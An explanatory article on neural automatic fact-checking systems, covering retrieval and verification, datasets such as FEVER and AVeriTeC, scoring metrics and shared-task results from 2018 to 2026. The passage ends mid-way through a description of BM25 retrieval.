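# Deep neural networks in automatic fact checking: why they lead and where they fail

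## What an automatic fact checker does

An automatic fact checker is a program that takes a statement, called the claim, looks for written evidence about it and judges whether the evidence supports it. This judgement is called the verdict. Some systems also return a justification, a short explanation of how the evidence leads to the verdict. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, an American site launched in 2007, do the same work by hand. Checking a single claim can take them hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022), and the usual reason for automating the work is to save that time.

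Nearly all recent systems use deep neural networks, which learn the task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most divide the work between two components. A retriever searches a collection of documents, or the web, for passages relevant to the claim. A verifier then chooses the verdict based on the claim and those passages.

### One claim, step by step

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind one of the field's main datasets, gives the example claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The claim is false because Kauai belongs to Hawaii.

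A person or program must first pick the claim out of a speech, an article or a stream of posts, a step called claim detection. A detector drops opinions, such as "cubist art is beautiful", and statements for which nobody could collect evidence, such as "I woke up at 7 am today" (both examples come from Guo and colleagues). It may then rank the remaining claims by check-worthiness, meaning how much the public would want to know whether they are true. The Kauai claim is easily checkable but barely check-worthy. Check-worthiness is subjective, and a detector that learns from journalists' choices can pick up their biases. Researchers often treat detection as a separate problem and give the rest of the system a ready-made claim.

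Some systems next compare the claim with a database of finished fact-checks. If someone has already checked the claim, the system can return the old verdict and stop. In their survey of recent systems, *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models*, Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues (2024) call this step claim matching.

A new claim goes to the retriever. Thorne and colleagues built a simple baseline system that searched the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. It selected the five pages closest to the claim in wording, then the five closest sentences from those pages. For the Kauai claim, the useful sentence is "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island," but the word "Hawaiian" does not appear in the claim. This difficulty is common because a false claim often lacks the fact that would refute it, unlike a question, which usually contains the information needed to find its answer.

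In *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) tested whether a system could judge claims by their wording, without retrieving evidence, using 12,836 statements that PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. The best network used the statement's text and details about the speaker, and it chose the right rating 27.4% of the time. Always choosing the most common rating would have scored 20.8%, so the wording and speaker details provided some signal, but very little.

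The verifier then chooses among three verdicts in most datasets: supported, refuted and not enough information. For the Kauai claim it should return refuted. When there are several passages, the simplest method joins them into one string and produces one verdict for the lot. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) took another route in *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of real claims. Their baseline labelled each piece of evidence separately and then applied a fixed rule:

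- only supporting evidence gives supported;
- only refuting evidence gives refuted;
- both kinds together give a fourth verdict, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking;
- neither kind gives not enough evidence.

In the dataset itself, the fourth verdict also covers claims that are technically true but misleading. Guo and colleagues give the example "I have never lost a game of chess", which is true of anyone who has never played.

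A justification for the Kauai verdict might be that Kauai is one of the Hawaiian islands, so it cannot be the largest island of Fiji. Current systems easily produce such text, but its fluency doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave ChatGPT (the 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo, with no search) a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens. It correctly returned the verdict "supported", but backed it with a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist.

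### Judging a claim against a text

Verification is a form of textual entailment, an older problem in language processing also known as natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one text supports or contradicts another. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives the standard definition, which is looser than the one used in logic. One text entails another if people who read the first would normally conclude that the second is very probably true.

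The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane." This sentence entails that the person is outdoors on a horse, contradicts the hypothesis that the person is at a diner ordering an omelette, and leaves open whether the person is training the horse for a competition. These three relations correspond to the fact-checking labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The example comes from SNLI, a collection of more than 500,000 labelled sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

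Entailment is a relation between a claim and a text, so if the text is wrong, even a flawless verifier will return a verdict that matches the text but not the facts. Most systems never assess whether their evidence is reliable, which is why Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". Even a fairly reliable source can contradict itself. Thorne and colleagues found two Wikipedia pages that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st and 42nd in the world, so for either rank, one page supports the claim and the other refutes it.

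Such conflicts are common in science. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, ran their system on the claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had helped patients with coronavirus. It found one abstract reporting that viral loads fell after treatment and another reporting that the drug had failed. The correct verdict is "supported" for the first abstract and "refuted" for the second. Settling the claim would take a systematic review by a team of experts, so Wadden and colleagues ask only for a verdict on how each abstract bears on the claim.

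The distinction between "refuted" and "not enough information" is partly a convention. Many people would say that evidence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer refutes the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to choose "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to use their own knowledge of the world. Yet the Kauai refutation also depends on a fact missing from the evidence sentence, that Hawaiian islands are not in Fiji. Careful people could disagree about which label applies in such cases, and a network trained on one dataset learns the convention used in that dataset.

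The label "not enough information" is ambiguous in a second way. FEVER's annotators chose it when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, but a working system returns it when the passages it retrieved do not settle the claim, which may be because the retriever missed the right page.

### The neural networks inside

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple transformation to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A deep network has many layers. To set the weights, a training program runs an example with a known answer through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over many examples. Nobody specifies what the network should look for, so we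 can't tell from a high score whether it compares the claim with the evidence or relies on some easier clue it found in the training examples.

Neural networks take numbers as input, so the program first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one an embedding, a list of numbers. Training adjusts these lists until words with similar uses have similar lists. A sentence or paragraph can also have an embedding, and the closeness of two embeddings is used to measure how similar the texts are in meaning. Dense retrieval finds the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the claim's. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues used it to search 24,451 stored summaries of PolitiFact articles. Sparse retrieval, which the FEVER baseline used, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim.

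Nearly all current systems are based on the transformer, a network design from 2017. Each layer updates every token's list of numbers with information from the other tokens, computing how much to take from each. A transformer verifier receives the evidence and the claim as one string, so it can relate "Fiji" in the claim directly to "Hawaiian" in the evidence.

Training such a network from scratch on a few thousand fact-checks would not work well. Developers therefore pretrain it first, teaching it to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous amount of ordinary text. Pretraining takes a lot of computation but needs no human labels. Developers then fine-tune the network on labelled examples of the task, which takes much less computation. Wadden and colleagues built a typical verifier this way, fine-tuning a network in the style of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Given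 a claim and evidence sentences, the verifier assigns a probability to each of three verdicts and picks the most probable one.

Training examples strongly affect accuracy. Thorne and colleagues tested an entailment network from before the pretraining era on FEVER claims, giving it the correct evidence for each. The network chose the right verdict 38.5% of the time after training on SNLI's sentence pairs, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and 80.8% of the time after training on FEVER's own claims.

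A large language model (LLM) is a very large network, nowadays a transformer, trained to predict the next token of a text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a verdict in plain language without fine-tuning the model for fact checking. Without retrieved evidence, the model answers from what its weights retain of the pretraining text, which may be out of date, and it sometimes invents support, as in the dandelion case. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved passages to the model's input before it answers. This keeps the retriever, but the language model replaces the verifier and usually writes the justification too.

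### The main datasets

Researchers train and compare these systems on collections of claims with known verdicts. Most of these collections also include gold evidence, the passages that human annotators judged sufficient for the verdict.

FEVER (2018) has 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote them from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. The evidence for checking the claims also comes from Wikipedia.

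**AVeriTeC** (2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Its evidence consists of questions and answers backed by web sources, which predate the claim where possible. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), it also supplies roughly 1,000 web articles per claim for researchers who prefer not to depend on a live search engine.

**SciFact** (Wadden et al., 2020) pairs 1,409 expert-written scientific claims with a collection of 5,183 abstracts. A later extension, SciFact-Open, searches a broader scientific literature, according to *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026).

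**ClimateCheck** checks social media claims about the climate against scientific abstracts. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 958 claims and 4,927 labelled claim-abstract pairs.

Some datasets, including Wang's LIAR, are drawn from PolitiFact's archive. DeVerna and colleagues gathered 24,611 claims from 2007 to October 2024. The verdicts are PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which grade how truthful a statement is rather than whether a given passage supports or contradicts it.

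The mix of verdicts depends on where the claims come from. Journalists mostly pick claims that look false, and 62% of AVeriTeC's test claims are refuted. In ClimateCheck, only about 15% of the pairs are labelled "refutes". A single label can also hide uncertainty about the verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group annotate 100 AVeriTeC claims afresh, and agreement between the two sets of verdicts was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

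### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right verdict. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the others. If 80 of 100 claims are refuted, 15 are supported and 5 lack evidence, a useless system that answers "refuted" every time is still 80% accurate.

Macro-F1 penalizes a system that does well only on common verdicts. It is the plain average of F1 over the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For each verdict, precision is the share of the system's answers with that verdict that are right, and recall is the share of the claims deserving that verdict that receive it.

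| Correct verdict | Claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Supported | 15 | none given, counts as 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not enough information | 5 | none given, counts as 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of 0.89, 0 and 0 is about 0.30. Some researchers instead report a weighted F1, in which each verdict counts in proportion to its number of claims. The same useless system then scores 0.71, so it matters which F1 a paper uses. ClimateCheck uses weighted F1 for verification.

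Real systems show a milder version of the pattern. On AVeriTeC, gpt-3.5-turbo had an F1 of 0.71 on refuted claims and 0.62 on supported ones, but 0.20 on claims without enough evidence and 0.02 on claims with conflicting evidence. Its macro-F1 was 0.39.

Retrievers are usually measured by recall at k, the share of the gold evidence that appears among the first k passages. A larger k raises recall but gives the verifier more irrelevant text. Thorne and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of claims for which all the needed pages were retrieved. Their baseline retrieved them all for 55.3% of claims with five pages and 86.6% with a hundred. Perfect recall is sometimes impossible when k is small, as in ClimateCheck, where 172 test claims have 1,015 supporting or refuting abstracts, almost six per claim, and a list of five cannot hold them all. Gold evidence is also incomplete. FEVER's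 annotators found only about 72% of the evidence that expert annotators found with no suggested time limit, so a retriever can be marked down for returning a good passage.

Some scores count a verdict only if the evidence is also right. The FEVER baseline chose the correct verdict for 50.9% of test claims, but this fell to 31.9% when supported and refuted verdicts also needed the right evidence sentences. ClimateCheck instead adds recall at 5 to the verification F1, so its combined score can exceed 1.

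The same fact may appear on many web pages in different wordings, so AVeriTeC's scoring program measures how closely the system's questions and answers match the annotators'. It gives no credit below a cut-off, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend setting at 0.25. When they compared two sets of human annotations of the same claims, the average match was only 0.22. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one person might look up the country's rank in Africa and another the litres per head. Either can provide adequate evidence, but the program may mark one of them wrong.

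## Shared tasks: how neural systems took the lead

In a shared task, organisers publish training data, keep the answers to a test set secret and rank every team's system by the same score. Much of the evidence that neural networks make the best automatic fact checkers comes from two such competitions, FEVER and AVeriTeC, each built on the dataset of the same name.

### Before the neural systems

Early systems relied on features of the text that people chose by hand. ClaimBuster, which researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington built in the mid-2010s, ranked sentences from US presidential debates by check-worthiness. Its classifier was a support vector machine, which represents each sentence as a point in a space of features and draws a boundary between the classes. The features included the sentence's words, length, sentiment and parts of speech. The classifier picked out claims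 for journalists to check but did not judge whether they were true.

Wang tested the same family of methods on predicting verdicts for the PolitiFact statements in LIAR. From the text alone, a support vector machine predicted the correct one of six ratings 25.5% of the time and logistic regression 24.7%, against 20.8% for always giving the most common rating. The neural networks had no clear lead. One that detects short word patterns reached 27.0%, but one that processes the sentence word by word reached 23.3%, below both older methods.

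Another approach was to look the claim up in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Kauai, part of, Hawaii). Entrants in the 2017 WSDM Cup had to assess such triples, using 818,023 triples from the database Freebase. Lookup is quick and easy to audit, but it works only if somebody has entered the fact and a program can reduce the claim to a triple. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018) presents its system as a way to do without such databases and work directly from Wikipedia's sentences. Another team in the 2018 FEVER shared task still queried a graph, but only to find the right Wikipedia pages.

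The datasets were too small to compare these approaches properly. Thorne and colleagues report that the 2017 Fake News Challenge drew 50 teams but had only 300 claims. Their own dataset, FEVER, was several hundred times larger.

### FEVER 2018: aligning the claim with the evidence

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that 19 of the 23 teams in the first FEVER competition beat the official baseline. They ranked the teams by FEVER score, the share of claims for which a system gives the right verdict and returns at least one complete set of gold evidence sentences. A system may submit up to five sentences per claim. Claims whose correct verdict is "not enough information" need no evidence.

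The baseline found evidence by simple word matching and checked the claim against it with a decomposable attention model. This model pairs each word of the claim with the most similar words in the evidence, compares the words in each pair and adds up the comparisons, ignoring word order. The baseline had a FEVER score of 27.45% on the competition's test set.

The winning team, from the University of North Carolina (UNC), scored 64.21%. Its verifier also aligned words, but with much more context. Nie and colleagues describe the steps:

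1. An LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, reads the claim and the evidence in both directions. Each word gets a list of numbers that depends on its neighbours.
2. The network multiplies the two sets of lists, E = UᵀV, so that the entry e_ij measures how well word i of one text matches word j of the other.
3. Each word receives a weighted average of the words in the other text, with the best matches weighing most. In the Kauai example, "Fiji's" in the claim might receive an average dominated by "Hawaiian".
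4. Another LSTM reads every word together with its average, the difference between the two and their product. The network then keeps only the largest value in each position.
5. The last layers turn the result into three numbers, one for each verdict.

The UNC team still used some hand-chosen information. It gave its verifier features from WordNet, a human-compiled dictionary of word relations, and used page-view counts to help rank Wikipedia pages.

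### Reading claim and passage together

BERT-type verifiers, which took over the leaderboard in 2019, read the claim and the evidence as one string, so they have no separate alignment step. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) set out the calculation in *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network*. The string consists of a start marker, the claim, a separator, the title of the Wikipedia page and the evidence sentence. BERT turns it into a table H with one list of numbers per token. Training adjusts the network until the list at the start marker, z = H₀, holds what the verdict depends on, so this list serves as a summary of the whole pair.

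A final layer multiplies z by a small matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result, which gives one score s for each verdict. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(refuted) = exp(s_refuted) / [exp(s_supported) + exp(s_refuted) + exp(s_not enough)]

Suppose the scores for the Kauai claim are 1.0 for supported, 3.0 for refuted and 0.5 for not enough information (invented numbers). Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 1.65. Dividing each by their sum, about 24.5, gives probabilities of 11%, 82% and 7%, so the verifier answers "refuted". Because the probabilities always add up to one, the verifier always gives an answer, and it returns "not enough information" only when that score is the highest.

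*BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification* (2019) uses BERT both to choose the evidence sentences and to decide the verdict. It reports a FEVER score of 69.66%, second on the leaderboard at the time, from a single system that did not use the common technique of averaging several networks.

### Combining several passages

Some claims need more than one passage. FEVER's example is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another gives the county's population rank. Neither sentence is enough to verify the claim, so a verifier that judges each one separately will fail. Joining the sentences into one string solves this in principle, but the verifier then has to find the link among irrelevant text.

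Graph networks make the links explicit. In the system of Liu and colleagues, called KGAT, each of the five retrieved sentences forms a node together with the claim, and every node connects to every other. To decide what one node should take from another, the network measures the similarity of every pair of tokens between them. It then summarises those similarities with 21 bell-shaped functions, called kernels, each of which responds to matches of a certain strength. One responds to exact matches, for instance, and others to looser ones. The nodes exchange information in proportion to the resulting weights, and then each node makes its own prediction. The final probability of a verdict y is a weighted average over the nodes:

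P(y) = Σ P(y | node) × P(node)

where P(node) measures how relevant that sentence is to the claim.

The table gives these verifiers' results on the FEVER test set. ESIM is an LSTM-based alignment network much like UNC's, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT pretrained on more text.

| Verifier | What chose the sentences | Verdict accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention (2018 baseline) | word matching | 48.84 | 27.45 |
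| ESIM (Athene, third in 2018) | ESIM | 65.46 | 61.58 |
| UNC matching network (2018 winner) | matching network | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| BERT, sentences joined (2019) | ESIM | 71.01 | 65.64 |
| GEAR, an earlier graph network (2019) | ESIM | 71.60 | 67.10 |
| KGAT with BERT Base (2019) | ESIM | 72.48 | 68.16 |
| KGAT with BERT Base (2019) | BERT | 72.81 | 69.40 |
| KGAT with RoBERTa Large (2019) | BERT | 74.07 | 70.38 |

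With the same sentence selector, KGAT gained 2.5 points over plain BERT. It could not have gained much more, because few FEVER claims need evidence from several sentences. Malon (2019), in *Team Papelo*, counted 623 such claims among 9,999 in half of the development set, and thought many of them needed only one sentence. The biggest jump in the table, from 27 to over 60, came in 2018, before BERT, when teams replaced both the baseline's evidence search and its verifier. Because they made both changes at the same time, the leaderboard scores don't show how much each contributed.

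### Prompted language models: AVeriTeC 2024

A prompted LLM needs no verdict layer and often no fine-tuning. The system built by the team AIC CTU, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, is very simple. It retrieves ten passages with their surrounding text, up to 60,000 characters (around 33 pages), and puts them all into one prompt with a few worked examples (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*). The model then writes up to ten questions that would settle the claim, answers them from the passages and names a source for each answer. It also rates each of the four possible verdicts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the system returns the verdict with the highest rating.

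Neural systems led the first AVeriTeC competition. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the 21 entries beat the baseline, which combined an older language model with BERT. The winner, TUDA_MAI, scored 63%, against 11% for the baseline. TUDA_MAI used OpenAI's GPT-4o for every step except the passage search, and four of the top five teams chose their verdicts with GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

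The exception was HUMANE, which came second with 57%. *HerO at AVeriTeC* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes its system, which uses only publicly available models, with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 of 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as verifier. HUMANE may even have been ahead if we count only correct verdicts and ignore the evidence. On the public development set, *ClaimCheck* lists HUMANE's system at 75.2% accuracy and TUDA_MAI's, under the name InFact, at 72.4%.

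The three entrants known to have used a BERT-type verifier for the verdict did poorly, scoring 22%, 21% and 18%. FZI-WIM also did poorly, scoring 20%, even though it used an LLM, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. These systems also differed in the questions they generated and the evidence they found, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier.

Two further facts slightly weaken the 2024 results. For some claims, the organisers' document collection contained a fact-checker's article about that very claim, so a system could copy the verdict. The organisers removed these articles after the competition. They also checked 20 doubtful answers from each of the top four systems by hand against the cited documents. The documents supported all 20 of TUDA_MAI's answers, 19 of HUMANE's and 17 of AIC CTU's, but only 12 from the fourth-placed team, Dunamu-ml.

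### How AVeriTeC counts a correct answer

AVeriTeC counts a verdict only if the system's questions and answers come close enough to the annotators'. In 2024 the organisers compared the two using METEOR, a measure of how many words two texts share, with some allowance for word forms and synonyms. The scoring program found the best one-to-one matching between the two sets and averaged the results over the annotators' pairs:

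u = (1 / number of annotators' pairs) × (highest possible sum of METEOR scores)

The cut-off for u was 0.25.

This measure was nearly useless for judging evidence. When people rated 278 pieces of system evidence for how well they covered the annotators' evidence, the correlation between their ratings and u was 0.005, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. One system's evidence contradicted the annotators' evidence by giving different numbers, but still scored high because the wording was similar. Repeating questions could also raise a score. When the organisers added two copies of every question to their own baseline, its AVeriTeC score rose by half a point.

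For 2025 they switched to Ev2R, in which a language model acts as judge. It splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks whether the system's evidence supports each one. The evidence score is the share that it does support:

recall = (supported facts) / (all facts in the annotators' evidence)

A verdict counts only if recall is above 0.5. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.40 between the recall score and human ratings of coverage. This is far better than before, though the score still does not match those ratings closely.

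### AVeriTeC 2025: small open models

The rules also changed in 2025. Closed models are expensive and their providers alter or withdraw them, which makes results hard to reproduce. As *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains, the organisers therefore wanted systems to use only open models and to check each claim in under a minute on a standard machine with a single graphics card and 23 gigabytes of graphics memory. The organisers ran every system on 1,000 new claims from 2024. Seven of the eight submissions worked, and six of those beat the baseline, a slimmed-down version of HUMANE's 2024 system with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

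AIC CTU won with 0.33, against 0.20 for the baseline. The previous winner scored 0.63, but the two years' scores can't be compared because the claims, the evidence measure, the cut-off and the permitted models had all changed.

Ullrich and Drchal reprint both the new and the old score for the 2025 baseline and the six systems that beat it:

| System | New score | Old score | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
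| AIC CTU | 0.33 | 0.41 | 54 |
| HUMANE | 0.27 | 0.45 | 29 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.25 | 0.16 | 32 |
| FZIGOT | 0.24 | 0.46 | 19 |
| EFC | 0.20 | 0.49 | 7 |
| Checkmate | 0.20 | 0.38 | 22 |
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.50 | 34 |

Under the old scoring method, the baseline would have finished first in 2025 and the winner, AIC CTU, fifth. AIC CTU's system had come third in 2024, and Ullrich and Drchal, who were surprised to win, attribute part of its rise to the new method. The new scores agree better with people's judgments, so the 2025 ranking is probably more trustworthy than the 2024 one, although people's ratings of a small sample put the 2024 teams in a similar order.

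The systems remained bad at two of the four verdicts. No 2025 system scored above 0.1 on claims without enough evidence or above 0.06 on claims with conflicting evidence. There were only about 42 claims without enough evidence and 17 with conflicting evidence, so a score of 0.06 on the conflicting claims amounts to a single claim. In 2024 the winner scored 0.12 and 0.19 on these verdicts, and the average over all teams was 0.06 on both. Ignoring these verdicts is a sensible way to compete. Papelo, which came fifth in 2024, stopped its system from giving either one after finding that the language model predicted them too often.

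Human ratings suggest that the verifiers make errors of their own, beyond those caused by poor evidence search. The raters first judged which verdict the system's own evidence justified. In 2024, when they found the evidence insufficient, the system had agreed only 22% of the time and had answered "supported" or "refuted" 72% of the time. The 2025 figures were 24% and 70%. The samples are small (68 and 37 cases), but the pattern was the same in both years.

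Numerical claims were another weak point in 2025. AIC CTU scored 0.17 on them and 0.40 on claims about events and properties. Another competition series, CheckThat!, has a task on numerical and temporal claims. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a new reasoning component for that task.

### The 2026 round

The FEVER organisers moved on to claims that combine text with an image. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on six teams, all of which beat the baseline score of 0.11. The organisers allowed closed models again, and teams using them took the top three places. HUMANE won with 0.55 using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by ADA-AGGR with 0.54 using Gemini 3 Pro and AIC CTU with 0.35 using GPT-5.1. The two teams known to have used small open models, versions of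 Qwen with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 0.26 and 0.24.

A system using Gemini 3 Pro lost narrowly to one using the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the better model did not decide the ranking. HUMANE had recovered web pages that the organisers' software had failed to read, which gave it 24% more text evidence about the claims' wording. The cut-off and the judging model were new, so these scores can't be compared with those of 2025.

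Results on the rare verdicts hardly improved. HUMANE correctly labelled none of the roughly 21 claims with insufficient evidence and about two of the seven with conflicting evidence. The baseline, which used the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better than every entrant on insufficient evidence, though its score of 0.19 amounts to only four correct verdicts. The newest models in this round date from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

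### Why neural systems won

Researchers usually give four reasons for the success of neural fact checkers. The competitions and related experiments can partly test each one.

**Learned representations match paraphrases.** A claim and its evidence often state the same fact in different words, such as "film" and "movie". On FEVER, Thorne and colleagues compared a classifier based on word counts with the decomposable attention model, which uses learned word representations, giving both the same evidence. With gold evidence, the word-count classifier chose the right verdict for 65.1% of claims and the attention model for 80.8%. With evidence retrieved by the baseline system, the figures were 41.9% and 52.1%. The word-count classifier was also a small neural network, with one hidden layer, so the gap measures the value of learned word representations and alignment rather than of neural networks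 in general.

The University of Arizona's entry in the 2018 competition used a verifier built on hand-made features, such as the share of negated verbs, the presence of antonyms and the overlap in nouns. It used the baseline's evidence unchanged, so only the verifier differed. It chose the right verdict for 36.9% of claims, against 48.8% for the baseline, and its FEVER score was 19.00%, against 27.45%. This is the competition's cleanest comparison of old and new methods, but it's unfair because the Arizona team called its model work in progress and deliberately avoided word identities, hoping that the model would carry over to other subjects. Another team, SIRIUS-LTG, tried gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong non-neural method, and found that decomposable attention worked better.

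So learned representations help. These experiments don't show that they help by recognizing paraphrases, because nobody sorted the claims by how many words they shared with their evidence.

**Pretraining transfers knowledge from unlabelled text.** Malon gave two verifiers the same Wikipedia sentences. An ESIM network reached 63.9% accuracy on claims, and a transformer that OpenAI had pretrained on thousands of books reached 82.3%. But the transformer also has a different design and handles rare names better because it splits them into pieces. ESIM treats all unknown words as the same word, which makes it much harder to tell one person or place from another. When Malon gave ESIM 10,000 separate placeholders for unknown words, its accuracy in another setting rose from 56.1% to 58.6%. Malon didn't train the same transformer without pretraining, the comparison needed to isolate the effect of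 pretraining.

The FEVER table offers a second test of pretraining, which probably accounts for much of the progress there between 2018 and 2019. The joined-sentence BERT verifier used the same method for finding pages and sentences as Athene's ESIM verifier, but its verdict accuracy was 5.6 points higher. After 2019, more pretraining added little. Replacing BERT Large in KGAT with RoBERTa Large, which has nearly the same design but much more pretraining, raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.1%.

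On AVeriTeC, a newer, smaller model has matched or beaten older, larger ones. Ullrich and Drchal changed only the language model, keeping the retrieved passages and the prompt fixed. On the development set, GPT-4o from May 2024 scored 0.40, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.39, and Qwen3, a 2025 model with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.41 or 0.42 depending on whether it wrote out its reasoning first. Akhtar and colleagues made a similar swap on the 2025 test set, where Qwen3 (0.33) beat both GPT-4o (0.27) and the smaller GPT-4o-mini (0.32). They treat this result as preliminary because they had not tuned the prompt for the OpenAI models. Qwen3 may also have had an unfair advantage, since its training data probably runs to March 2025 and could have included articles about the 2024 claims in the test.

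**One kind of network serves every stage.** UNC's 2018 system used the same network design to rank documents, select sentences and choose verdicts. It beat the runner-up by 1.7 points, but it also had the extra features mentioned above, so the margin can't be attributed to the shared design. AIC CTU's 2025 system is stronger evidence for a single design, since one call to one model produced the questions, answers and verdict, although a separate embedding model found the passages. Papelo's 2024 system, by contrast, worked better when a small T5 model wrote the first question and GPT-4o wrote the later ones than when one model wrote them all. The benefit of a single design seems to be mostly practical. A small team can build a whole fact checker from one model and a prompt, and replace the model when a better one appears.

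**Large datasets and leaderboards favour neural models.** Good evidence from FEVER supports the point about dataset size. Thorne and colleagues trained their verifiers on different amounts of data. With fewer than about 6,000 claims, the neural model, decomposable attention, gave unstable results. Its accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims and overtook the word-count classifier. With only a few hundred claims, it would have had no dependable advantage.

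This explanation no longer holds for LLMs. AVeriTeC has only 3,068 training claims, and in 2025 just two of the seven teams fine-tuned any part of their systems on them. The winner used them only to pick examples for its prompt. Pretraining, together with general training in following instructions, replaced labelled claims.

Leaderboards influence what people build. The organisers publish the code of a neural baseline, and entrants start from it. In 2025, five of the seven teams ran their models with the same software as the baseline. The scoring may also influence what people build, since a language model now scores the evidence that other language models write. No experiment has measured whether this favours those models over a system that returns sentences from its sources.

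### What the missing baselines would have told us

A leaderboard ranks only the systems that people entered, so it can't show that a task requires a neural system unless someone also enters a simple non-neural one. Thorne and colleagues suggested natural logic, which derives one sentence from another by fixed rules, as an alternative for FEVER, but there is no record of anyone entering it in 2018. The official AVeriTeC baselines were all neural.

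Even a program that answered "not enough information" to every claim would have scored 33.3% in the 2018 FEVER shared task, ahead of the official baseline and eight of the 23 teams. A third of the test claims had that verdict, and the FEVER score requires no evidence for it.

AVeriTeC closes this loophole by requiring evidence for every verdict, but it leaves another because most of its claims are false. In the 2025 test set, 71.9% of claims were refuted, and AIC CTU received credit for 40% of those, so its evidence must have passed the cut-off on at least that many. A program that used AIC CTU's evidence and always answered "refuted" would have scored at least 0.40 × 0.719, or about 0.29, enough for second place. The same calculation for the winner of the 2026 round gives at least 0.44, well ahead of third place. These are minimums because the evidence may also have passed on refuted claims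 where the system chose the wrong verdict, so the program could even have won in 2025.

Such a program would be useless to a journalist. But until organisers enter one, along with a simple word-count classifier that reads the same evidence, we can't tell how much of a winning score comes from judging the claim and how much from finding the right pages. When researchers tested simple baselines on climate claims, some beat neural systems.

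## Comparisons of methods for finding evidence

Wikipedia alone contains about 20 million short passages, and a verifier may read only ten of them per claim. If the retriever leaves out a passage needed to check the claim, the verifier has to guess or return no verdict. The system has to choose search queries, and the retriever has to rank passages for each one.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages:

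- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a city in France.

The claim mentions neither Mira nor Alder. A search for its wording will probably find the first passage because "Acme" is a rare name. But the second passage shares only the word "born" with the claim, and the third shares only "France". In a large collection, thousands of useless passages, such as biographies of French-born founders of other companies, match the claim better than either of these.

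### Ranking by shared words

BM25, the standard method of sparse retrieval, dates from the 1990s. It gives a passage points for each query word it contains:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length)]

The sum runs over the words t of the query q, and f is the number of times t occurs in the passage d. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, makes rare words count for more:

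IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

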